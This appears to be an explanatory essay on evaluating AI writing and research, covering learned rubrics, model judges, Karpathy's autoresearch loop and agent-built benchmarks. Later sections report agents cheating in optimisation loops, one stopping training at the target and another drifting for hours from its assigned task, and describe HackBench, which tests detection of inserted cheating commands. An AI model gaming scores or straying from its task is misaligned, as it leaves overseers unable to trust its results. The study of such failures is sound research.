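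Models can make good criteria worse by rewording them. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), having a model expand expert-written criteria lowered agreement between model and human judges by 15 to 20%, probably because the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning or emphasis. Adding a few short examples to the expert-written criteria raised agreement by 3 to 4%.

### Model judges and published papers

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, a team based mainly at Meta, tried to infer criteria from experts' finished writing. They took published computer science papers, removed one section from each (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion), and had a model write a replacement.

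The replacement had to be about as long as the original. Without that rule, models wrote two or three times as much and tended to score higher for it.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges saw each pair of versions in both orders and chose the AI version as better in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The team then had GPT-5.6 design instructions for writing a rubric for each section, and the AI version won every time when scored on those rubrics.

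The judges might have been right, since Li and colleagues report no human verdicts on the same pairs. But in *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that experts prefer human writing in a related task. They recruited 105 annotators who had experience writing AI papers to compare anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23%.

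The annotators' choices ranked the human drafts first among ten sources, while a model judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked them eighth. Qwen3-235B agreed with another model about 75% of the time, so the two probably share some preferences. The AI systems in this study are older than those in Meta's, so the human lead may have narrowed since.

### Revising rubrics until the experts win

Li and colleagues call their method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. For academic papers, it works like this:

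1. **Collect expert passages.** A model, Muse Spark 1.1, rated the writing in 400 papers, and the team took the top 13. Four sections from each gave 52 passages, 32 for learning the criteria and 20 for checking them.
2. **Generate rivals.** Muse Spark wrote its own version of each passage.
3. **Score both versions.** Following a set of instructions, Muse Spark read the rest of the paper and wrote a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. It then scored both versions on each criterion from 0 to 10. The gap is the human version's score minus the model's.
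4. **Revise the instructions.** Another model, Kimi K2.6, saw which human passages had lost, along with the judge's brief reasons, and rewrote the instructions to widen the gap. It didn't see the passages themselves. A length limit made it consolidate the guidance instead of adding more and more requirements.
5. **Train a writer and repeat.** The team trained a model on rubrics from the best instructions, then looked for new criteria on which human writing still beat the trained model's.

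With the original instructions, the human passages in the checking set averaged 3.4, 4.2 points lower than the model's 7.6. The human passages first scored higher in the fourth of seven rounds of revision, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points in the fifth. Over the revisions, the human average rose to 5.0 and the model's fell to 2.7. Three quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model's writing, and the best human passages in the collection still received only half marks.

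The peak is the best of seven results on 20 passages from five papers, so it may be partly due to chance. It also depends on which model revises the instructions. When Claude Opus 5 revised them, the gap reached only +0.81 with the same judge.

### Rewarding omission

The original instructions required the rubric writer to name the specific claims, methods and results that a good section must convey. An introduction or conclusion could therefore earn points by retelling the whole paper, and human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

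Suppose a paper presents a program that detects forged signatures. The human-written conclusion explains why banks should check doubtful cases by hand. The model's conclusion repeats the size of the dataset, the design of the program and its accuracy to one decimal place. A rubric that lists the paper's main facts will score the model's version higher, even though a reader who has reached the conclusion already knows those facts.

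The revised instructions make this kind of repetition the most serious fault:

| | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Does the section convey the paper's specific content? | Does the section do its own job and no other section's? |
| Accurate detail that belongs elsewhere | No specific penalty | One minor case limits that criterion to 5 out of 10 |
| Leaving out a central method or result | Can cost points | Often a sign of good judgement |
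| Related work | Covers the themes of earlier research | Must not mention the authors' own method |

Keeping to the section's purpose accounts for 35 to 40% of the weight, and choosing the right material for another 25 to 30%. By contrast, the medical rubrics that led models to pad their answers put about 90% of their weight on what an answer contained. Here, comparison with expert writing revealed a kind of criterion that rubric writers tend to forget.

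Some of the new rules seem too strict. One forbids exact numerical results in an introduction, but many good introductions state a key result as a number. Li and colleagues break this rule in the same paper, where they introduce another experiment by giving its scores before and after training. The revised instructions also call for severe deductions, which may suit Muse Spark's habits better than those of a writer who tends to be vague.

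### Training a writer on the learned rubrics

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. They learned three sets of rubrics in turn, trained on the first two and kept the third for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the results, which the team scaled so that the human originals score 10:

| Writer | First set | Second set | Third set |
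|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, Qwen scored higher than the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but much lower than before on the second set. Training had apparently given it new faults that the first rubrics didn't penalise. The second round removed most of them, which is a good reason to update criteria as a model changes.

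On the second set, most of the AI writers, including Qwen before any training, also score above the humans. The team had learned those rubrics by looking for faults in Qwen after one round of training, so the rubrics may describe that model's peculiarities better than they describe good writing. Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score across the three sets, which puts the trained Qwen ahead of every other model at 9.6. On the third set, the only one it hadn't trained on, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5.

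In a small blind test, the researchers compared sections that Qwen wrote for their own papers before and after it was trained. They preferred the trained version 16 times and the untrained one twice. The untrained model tended to write a short version of the whole paper, with unnecessary numbers.

The team also applied one round of the method to fiction, using novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners. After training, the model's score for continuing a story rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and the researchers preferred the trained model's version in 19 of 20 comparisons.

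The margins are large, but neither test compared the trained model with the human author. The raters also knew what the method was meant to fix. A condensed version of the whole paper is easy to recognise, so they may sometimes have guessed which text was which. Outside readers would give better evidence.

The method did much less for Wikipedia articles. The expert text came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had recognised for quality. Training raised Qwen's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues partly blame a weak training judge, which measured a gap of 1.10 between human and AI writing, compared with 2.64 for GPT-5.6. But the same judge also measured only about half of GPT-5.6's gap on stories, where training worked.

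A lack of knowledge may matter more. Qwen had to write each Wikipedia section from only the article's title and the section's heading, whereas the other tasks supplied the rest of the paper or the story so far. A better rubric can teach a model to select facts well, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

### Good writing or human writing?

RL-XAR assumes that the expert's passage is better than the model's, so it rewards any criterion that separates the two, including one that only detects human authorship. The researchers told the model revising the instructions to look for real differences in quality and avoid "superficial tells". But the revised instructions require a rubric to "separate genuinely excellent human writing from competent model completions", which could also describe an AI detector.

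Li and colleagues checked this by applying the learned rubrics to human papers of different quality. The best papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions, average ones 0.95 higher and weak ones 0.37 higher. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, these margins would have been about equal, so the rubrics seem to measure some real quality.

However, the paper's description of its data suggests that a model sorted the papers into these groups, just as a model chose the expert passages. The model's ratings covered conciseness and structure, which the learned rubrics also reward, so the check may mainly show that two model-based measures agree. It is also unclear whether the weak papers lead because GPT-5.6 writes worse than the weakest of these authors or because the rubrics give human text some credit just for being human.

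The stories provide some evidence against the suspicion. Training raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while human sentences averaged 17. A rubric that rewarded resemblance to human prose should have penalised this, but the score rose. The team then added a short program that lowered the reward when features such as sentence length and punctuation strayed far from the original author's. The average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The learned rubric evidently missed a change in style that is easy to measure.

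A better test would use pairs in which experts preferred the AI text. A rubric that measures quality should usually score the AI text higher in these pairs, while one that detects authorship should score the human text higher. The 208 comparisons that AI systems won in LitReview Arena would be a good place to start.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the assumption by learning from experts' choices. They give their judge earlier comparisons on similar topics or between similarly structured reviews, along with research gaps that human authors had identified. Its ranking of the ten sources correlated with the experts' at 0.79, up from 0.47 without this material. Experts don't have to write criteria, but they still have to read and compare drafts. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a judge could entrench familiar styles and fashionable topics. Learning from prize-winning or highly rated work carries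 the same risk.

### What headache specialists noticed

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, tested how well doctors can tell expert writing from AI writing, and what they value in the writing. Ten specialists each wrote a short answer, with references, to one clinical question. Systems built on Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions in early 2025. Each specialist then reviewed all four answers to each of five questions they hadn't answered, without knowing who had written which.

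The rubric found almost no difference between the experts and Sonnet:

| | Experts | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference in usefulness came close. Yet reviewers preferred the expert's answer in 26 of 50 reviews, compared with about 12 expected if they had picked at random from the four answers. They also identified the expert's answer in 32 of the 50.

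Reviewers' comments mentioned several qualities outside the rubric's three main headings. They liked answers that interpreted the studies instead of listing them, anticipated a clinician's next question, and gave an opinion where the evidence was unsettled. Seven of the 32 reviews that identified the expert mentioned expert judgement, compared with one of the 18 that guessed wrong. Synthesis and up-to-date information came up only in reviews that guessed right, but in just three comments each, so this could easily be chance.

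Other clues had nothing to do with quality. Some reviewers recognised the human answer by its typing or grammar mistakes, and one such answer recommended inhaling "100%" without naming the substance. A rubric based on comparing expert and AI texts could therefore reward typos as well as clinical judgement.

In 24 of the 50 reviews, the specialist preferred an AI answer to the expert's. One reviewer correctly identified which answer a human had written but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges. RL-XAR would have treated the expert's answer as better in all of these cases. Developers could restrict the method to passages that other experts had preferred, but experts would then have to judge every passage before the learning began.

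## Autoresearch: running the loop and designing the evaluation

RL-XAR needed several models and rounds of training, but an optimisation loop can be much simpler. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. It lets an AI agent run unattended overnight experiments on the training of a small language model, and only three of its files matter.

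### Three files and a five-minute experiment

The first file, `prepare.py`, prepares the training data and contains the code that scores the model. The agent may not change it. The second, `train.py`, contains the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, `program.md`, holds instructions that a person writes in ordinary English. The agent reads them and then repeats four steps:

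1. It edits `train.py`, for example to add a layer to the model.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It runs the fixed evaluation on text that the model hasn't trained on.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

Limiting each experiment to five minutes allows about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night. The limit makes different ideas comparable, since a larger model has to learn enough in that time to make up for running more slowly. It also means the agent finds the best model for one particular machine, so people with different hardware can't compare scores.

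### Bits per byte

The score is called validation bits per byte. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, that token adds −log₂ *p* bits to the total, so a good prediction adds little. The evaluation then divides the total for all tokens by the length of the text in bytes (one byte per letter, space or punctuation mark in plain English).

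Take the 12-byte sentence "The cat sat.", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1/8 | 3 |
| " cat" | 1/64 | 6 |
| " sat." | 1/8 | 3 |

The total is 12 bits, so the score is 12/12, or 1. If a change to the model raises the probability of " cat" to 1/32, the total falls to 11 bits and the score improves to 0.92, since lower is better.

Dividing by bytes prevents a model from improving its score just by splitting text into more tokens. If a model split the same sentence into four tokens and still needed 12 bits, its average would fall from 4 bits per token to 3, although it predicted the text no better. Its average per byte would stay at 1 bit.

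One overnight run in March 2026 lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.970, so the typical probability the model gave each correct byte rose from about 50% to 51%. A program can measure this difference precisely, but the score doesn't show whether a person reading the model's output would notice it.

### What the agent found

Karpathy had already tuned his training code by hand and has trained such models for about two decades. In the No Priors interview *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he says that the agent, running overnight, still found things he had missed. He had forgotten to apply weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, to one part of the model, and some optimiser settings needed more tuning.

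In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied these to a larger model, which was a useful check because the agent hadn't optimised for it. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that some critics considered autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The agent improves on an old loop by making better guesses about what to try.

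Even here, the score doesn't measure every requirement. The larger model belongs to nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models, which keeps a public leaderboard. To get onto it, a change must be faster, work for models of different sizes, and have readable code that is not "too esoteric or hacky". Somebody has to read the code to judge that last requirement, as maintainers do with patches that pass their tests.

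### Moving the loop to customer support

Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, quickly adapted the loop to Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Willison (2026) reports that the resulting version ran 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations. Lütke had to supply a file of instructions and a script that ran Liquid's tests and measured its speed. This was easy because the tests already existed and a computer can time a program.

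Suppose an online shop wants to use the same loop to improve its customer support chatbot:

| | Training a small model | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent edits | Training code | The chatbot's instructions |
| One experiment | Five minutes of training | One set of test conversations |
| Rule for keeping a change | Keep it if the score improves | Keep it if the score improves |
| Test material | Text the model hasn't seen | Realistic customers with realistic problems |
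| Definition of success | Predicting the text | The right outcome, explained clearly and politely |
| Who decides | A short program | Programs, a model judge and staff who check the judge |

A programmer could adapt the first three rows in an afternoon. The other three require the shop to decide what good support is.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, sketches an evaluation of a shop's chatbot handling one refund. Programs check that the chatbot verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket within ten turns. A language model judges whether the chatbot showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the shop's policy.

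Anthropic offers this example only as an illustration, and the example assumes that the customer deserves the refund. Suppose the shop tests 50 conversations, and the customer deserves a refund in 45 of them. A chatbot that refunds everyone is right 90% of the time. A chatbot that examines each case and is right 85% of the time scores lower, so the loop would replace it with the first one. If only 25 of the 50 customers deserved a refund, the first chatbot would score 50% and the second 85%.

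Anthropic gives similar advice. Its tests for web search in its chatbot included both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, because testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything.

The shop would have more to decide. Another model can play the customers, but the shop has to make some of them confused, angry or dishonest. It also has to notice that a chatbot can earn full marks for clarity and empathy by promising a phone call that no employee will make. Karpathy accepts this limit on his method, saying in the interview, "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it."

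### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, by contrast, a written standard can be complete. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes a theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof. A program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the stated theorem is true, barring a bug in the checker. The program rejects proofs that are nearly right and gives no credit for length, and an agent can submit thousands of wrong proofs without learning how to get one accepted.

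Someone must still choose the theorem and translate it correctly. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In formal terms, for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the translator leaves out "larger than *n*", *p* = 3 works for every *n*, because 5 is also prime, and an agent can prove the statement in one line. The checker would correctly accept that proof, even though it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

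The missing condition is much like an unstated criterion in a rubric, but easier to find. The statement may take only a few lines even if the proof takes thousands, and a mathematician can compare those lines, and the definitions they use, with the usual statement of the conjecture. The shop has no such statement of good support to check its rubric against. The checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving or whether the proof helps anyone understand it.

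### Agents that design the evaluation

In autoresearch, a person supplies the evaluation. Li and colleagues, the Meta team that developed RL-XAR, also tested whether an agent could design the evaluation. In their AutoBenchmark experiment, Muse Spark 1.1 created benchmarks for AI research agents. It made ten tasks for each benchmark and had ten rounds to improve them.

In each round, the agent goes through these stages:

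1. **Propose.** The agent decides which ability to test, compares at least three designs and collects sources. It then writes the tasks, the grading criteria and a reference solution for each task. The reference solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1 under the agent's own criteria, which shows that somebody can pass.
2. **Test.** Muse Spark itself and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, attempt every task once. A judge scores their answers from 0 to 100. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.
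3. **Review.** Five judges, each with one question, decide whether the benchmark is any good.
4. **Choose a starting point.** The next round starts from the hardest version so far that passed all five reviews.

Without the review, the agent could win by setting impossible tasks. The judges therefore apply these checks:

| Check | What the benchmark must do |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | Measure the ability it claims to measure, not a side effect or a quirk of the grading |
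| Correctness | Have correct tasks, answers and scoring, with no leaked answers |
| Feasibility | Be solvable by a better agent with the materials supplied |
| Usefulness | Reward progress that would help real science or reveal something about research ability |
| Overall | Have no serious faults and be credible as a published benchmark |

The reviews caught faults that the scores couldn't reveal. In one benchmark, supposedly neutral files contained notes that gave away the answers, so the models got nearly everything right, as they would on a benchmark that was too easy. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page. One version scored 47.4, the lowest in its run at that point, but the feasibility judge rejected it, so the agent went back to an earlier one.

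Li and colleagues also varied how much a person helped the agent. With no direction, the agent had only general rules and chose the subject itself. With coarse direction, a person stated the benchmark's aim in one sentence. With detailed direction, a person wrote a full specification and chose the sources. In a fourth setting, the person also gave advice after seeing a round's results.

Two of the benchmarks show the effect of direction before the run. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, scored as follows on the final versions:

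| Benchmark | No direction | Coarse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | 98.0 | | |
| Rebuttal Bench | | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that left a strong model almost no room to improve. One sentence of direction helped somewhat, and a detailed specification helped more. On Rebuttal Bench, Muse Spark's score fell from 84.4 with the one sentence to 43.5 with the detailed specification. But the loop had picked the versions on which Muse Spark did worst, so Opus 5's scores are the fairer measure.

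### How much the scores show

Each benchmark has only ten tasks, so one task is worth ten points. The 6.3-point gap on Graveyard Bench is smaller than the effect of one task going from full marks to zero. The 17.2-point gap on Rebuttal Bench is more convincing, but it still amounts to less than two tasks.

The score of 98.0 comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose. Another undirected run might have picked a harder subject, so the comparison mixes the effect of direction with the effect of the subject. The detailed setting also added both a specification and a set of sources, and either could have made the difference.

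A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, gives a cleaner comparison. It tests whether a model can repair faults that make training worse without causing an error message. After five rounds the agent had stopped making progress, so Li and colleagues continued the run in two ways. In one, the agent finished the benchmark alone. In the other, a person told it to use jobs lasting several hours, complete files instead of excerpts, and tests of how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the benchmark the agent finished alone and 64.2 on the one made with a person's guidance. The two benchmarks had the same subject and sources, but this comparison too had one run of each kind.

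A harder benchmark isn't necessarily a better one. The five reviews address this, but the same model, Muse Spark, created the tasks, graded the answers and acted as all five judges. RubricArmor also used one model for every role.

Two tasks printed in the paper give reason for concern. Li and colleagues say that in Graveyard Bench, a model gets a neutral research goal with no mention of the failed idea and has to propose ten hypotheses. But the benchmark's printed task names the idea, which is to give farming households lockable boxes for pesticides to prevent self-poisoning. The model also gets the trial that found no significant benefit and has to decide whether the idea has been refuted. The task includes a warning that a plausible mechanism doesn't outweigh a large trial with a null result. A model can pass by reading carefully, which is a different ability from avoiding dead ends in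 its own proposals. If this task passed the construct validity check, the judge missed a basic mismatch.

The printed task from Rebuttal Bench has a more subtle problem. A reviewer raised concerns about a study of mice and later wrote that the authors' answers were satisfactory. In its answer key, the agent split the concerns into three and marked two as only partly resolved and the third as unresolved. The key may be right, since reviewers sometimes accept incomplete answers. But a model that agrees with the reviewer loses marks, so a low score could be due to a mistake in the key or to poor judgement by the model. The reference solution can't settle this, because the same agent wrote it and the criteria.

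### Agreement between experts

According to Anthropic's guide, "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict" on a good task. For Rebuttal Bench, two neuroscientists could test this by reading the exchange separately and labeling the three concerns. If they disagreed, the task would need more work before anyone used it to score a model.

The online shop could do the same with its refunds. If the chatbot refunds $90 to a customer who has lost the receipt, and one support manager passes the conversation while the other fails it, the managers probably have different rules in mind. Their disagreement gives the shop a reason to choose one rule and write it down. Similarly, Anthropic notes that engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas about unusual cases.

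Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a criterion is right, and requiring it could remove the tasks that depend most on their judgement. Anthropic concedes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive. A developer who kept only the tasks everyone agreed on might end up testing whether the report has enough references.

The guide recommends starting early with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because a team that waits has to work out its standards from a product already running. Every task should have a reference solution, and the instructions should mention everything the grader checks. If a strong model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is probably broken.

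Defining success also means deciding how reliable a system must be. If a chatbot handles a certain request correctly 75% of the time, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 98% of the time, but in all three only 42% of the time. The 98% figure is relevant to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, while the 42% figure matters more to a shop whose customers each expect the right answer the first time.

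Anthropic warns against grading the steps an agent took, since agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. Grading the result can go wrong too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the same model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991… After researchers corrected such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

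Anthropic therefore tells developers to read records of what the agent did before trusting a score. Unlike the developers of the chatbot for lecturers, it also suggests keeping tests that a system always passes, to catch later versions that get worse. The guide is based mainly on the experience of Anthropic and its customers, and includes few measurements of how much each practice helps.

### Problems with the loop itself

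One serious difficulty with loops is that a version can score well through luck. Suppose the agent tries 100 versions of the support chatbot, each of which handles 80% of requests correctly, and tests each on 50 requests. The best version will score about 93% on average, purely by chance.

The rule for keeping changes makes this worse, because a lucky score becomes the one to beat. If one version gets a lucky 46 out of 50, a better version that handles 85% of requests correctly has only about a 5% chance of beating it, so the loop will probably discard a real improvement. Repeating each test and requiring a minimum gain would help, but both take more time and money.

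Using the same test repeatedly also leads to overfitting, since the agent keeps whatever suits those 50 requests. A second set of requests that the loop never uses can reveal the overfitting. Luck affects Autoresearch less because its score averages over a lot of text, but the agent still chooses every change by its score on the same text.

Agents can also cheat. Li and colleagues report that METR saw agents stop training the moment they reached the target in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. METR needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish such brittle gains from real ones.

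In HackBench, another part of the Meta paper, Li and colleagues tested whether models can catch cheating in 169 records of AI research. The researchers had inserted the cheating themselves in 128 of these. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat, such as adding test data to the training set. They scored models on F1, which is 100 if a model identifies every cheating command and no others. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9.

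An agent may also drift from its assigned task. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an agent that was supposed to reduce memory use overnight. It instead spent twelve hours investigating how few of a model's weights it could keep without hurting performance.

Cost matters because most experiments fail. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It proposes measuring agents by the budget at which people become the cheaper way to make progress. Published records are a poor guide to the cost of an improvement because they leave out failed attempts.

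The same contest shows how much a good loop can achieve with a fixed target. According to METR (2026), 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. Fairly ordinary changes, such as adopting a new software library, account for a factor of about 21. Four of the records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One of those agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months.

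Some of these difficulties are partly problems of evaluation design, such as deciding how many requests to test, which ones to hold back and what counts as cheating. Thinking of good changes, keeping an agent on task and paying for failed experiments are problems of the loop, and they would remain even if the score measured quality perfectly. So the loop is easy to describe and to apply to a new task, but it isn't always easy to run well.

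### Whether agents will take over the evaluation

People may also lose their advantage in designing evaluations. In the interview, Karpathy agrees with the host's suggestion that a model could find which version of `program.md` led to the most progress and write a better one. That would automate most of what a person still does in autoresearch, apart from choosing the score.

AutoBenchmark goes further. Its agents found sources, built working tasks and used the judges' criticism to correct faults. Li and colleagues expect human direction to matter less as models improve. The experiment used one model as the designer, so a stronger model might already need less direction.

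Lower scores alone wouldn't show that agents had caught up. Outside experts could do a blind review of benchmarks designed with and without human direction. Researchers could also check whether agents that do well on a benchmark do better research elsewhere. An agent whose benchmarks passed both tests would have learned to design evaluations, at least for that kind of work.

Choosing what to evaluate may take longer to automate. Li and colleagues call deciding which problems are worth making difficult "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate". A model might learn some of this judgment from the problems researchers have chosen before, much as RL-XAR learns from published writing. But it would also learn to neglect the problems they neglected, unless someone pointed out what was missing.
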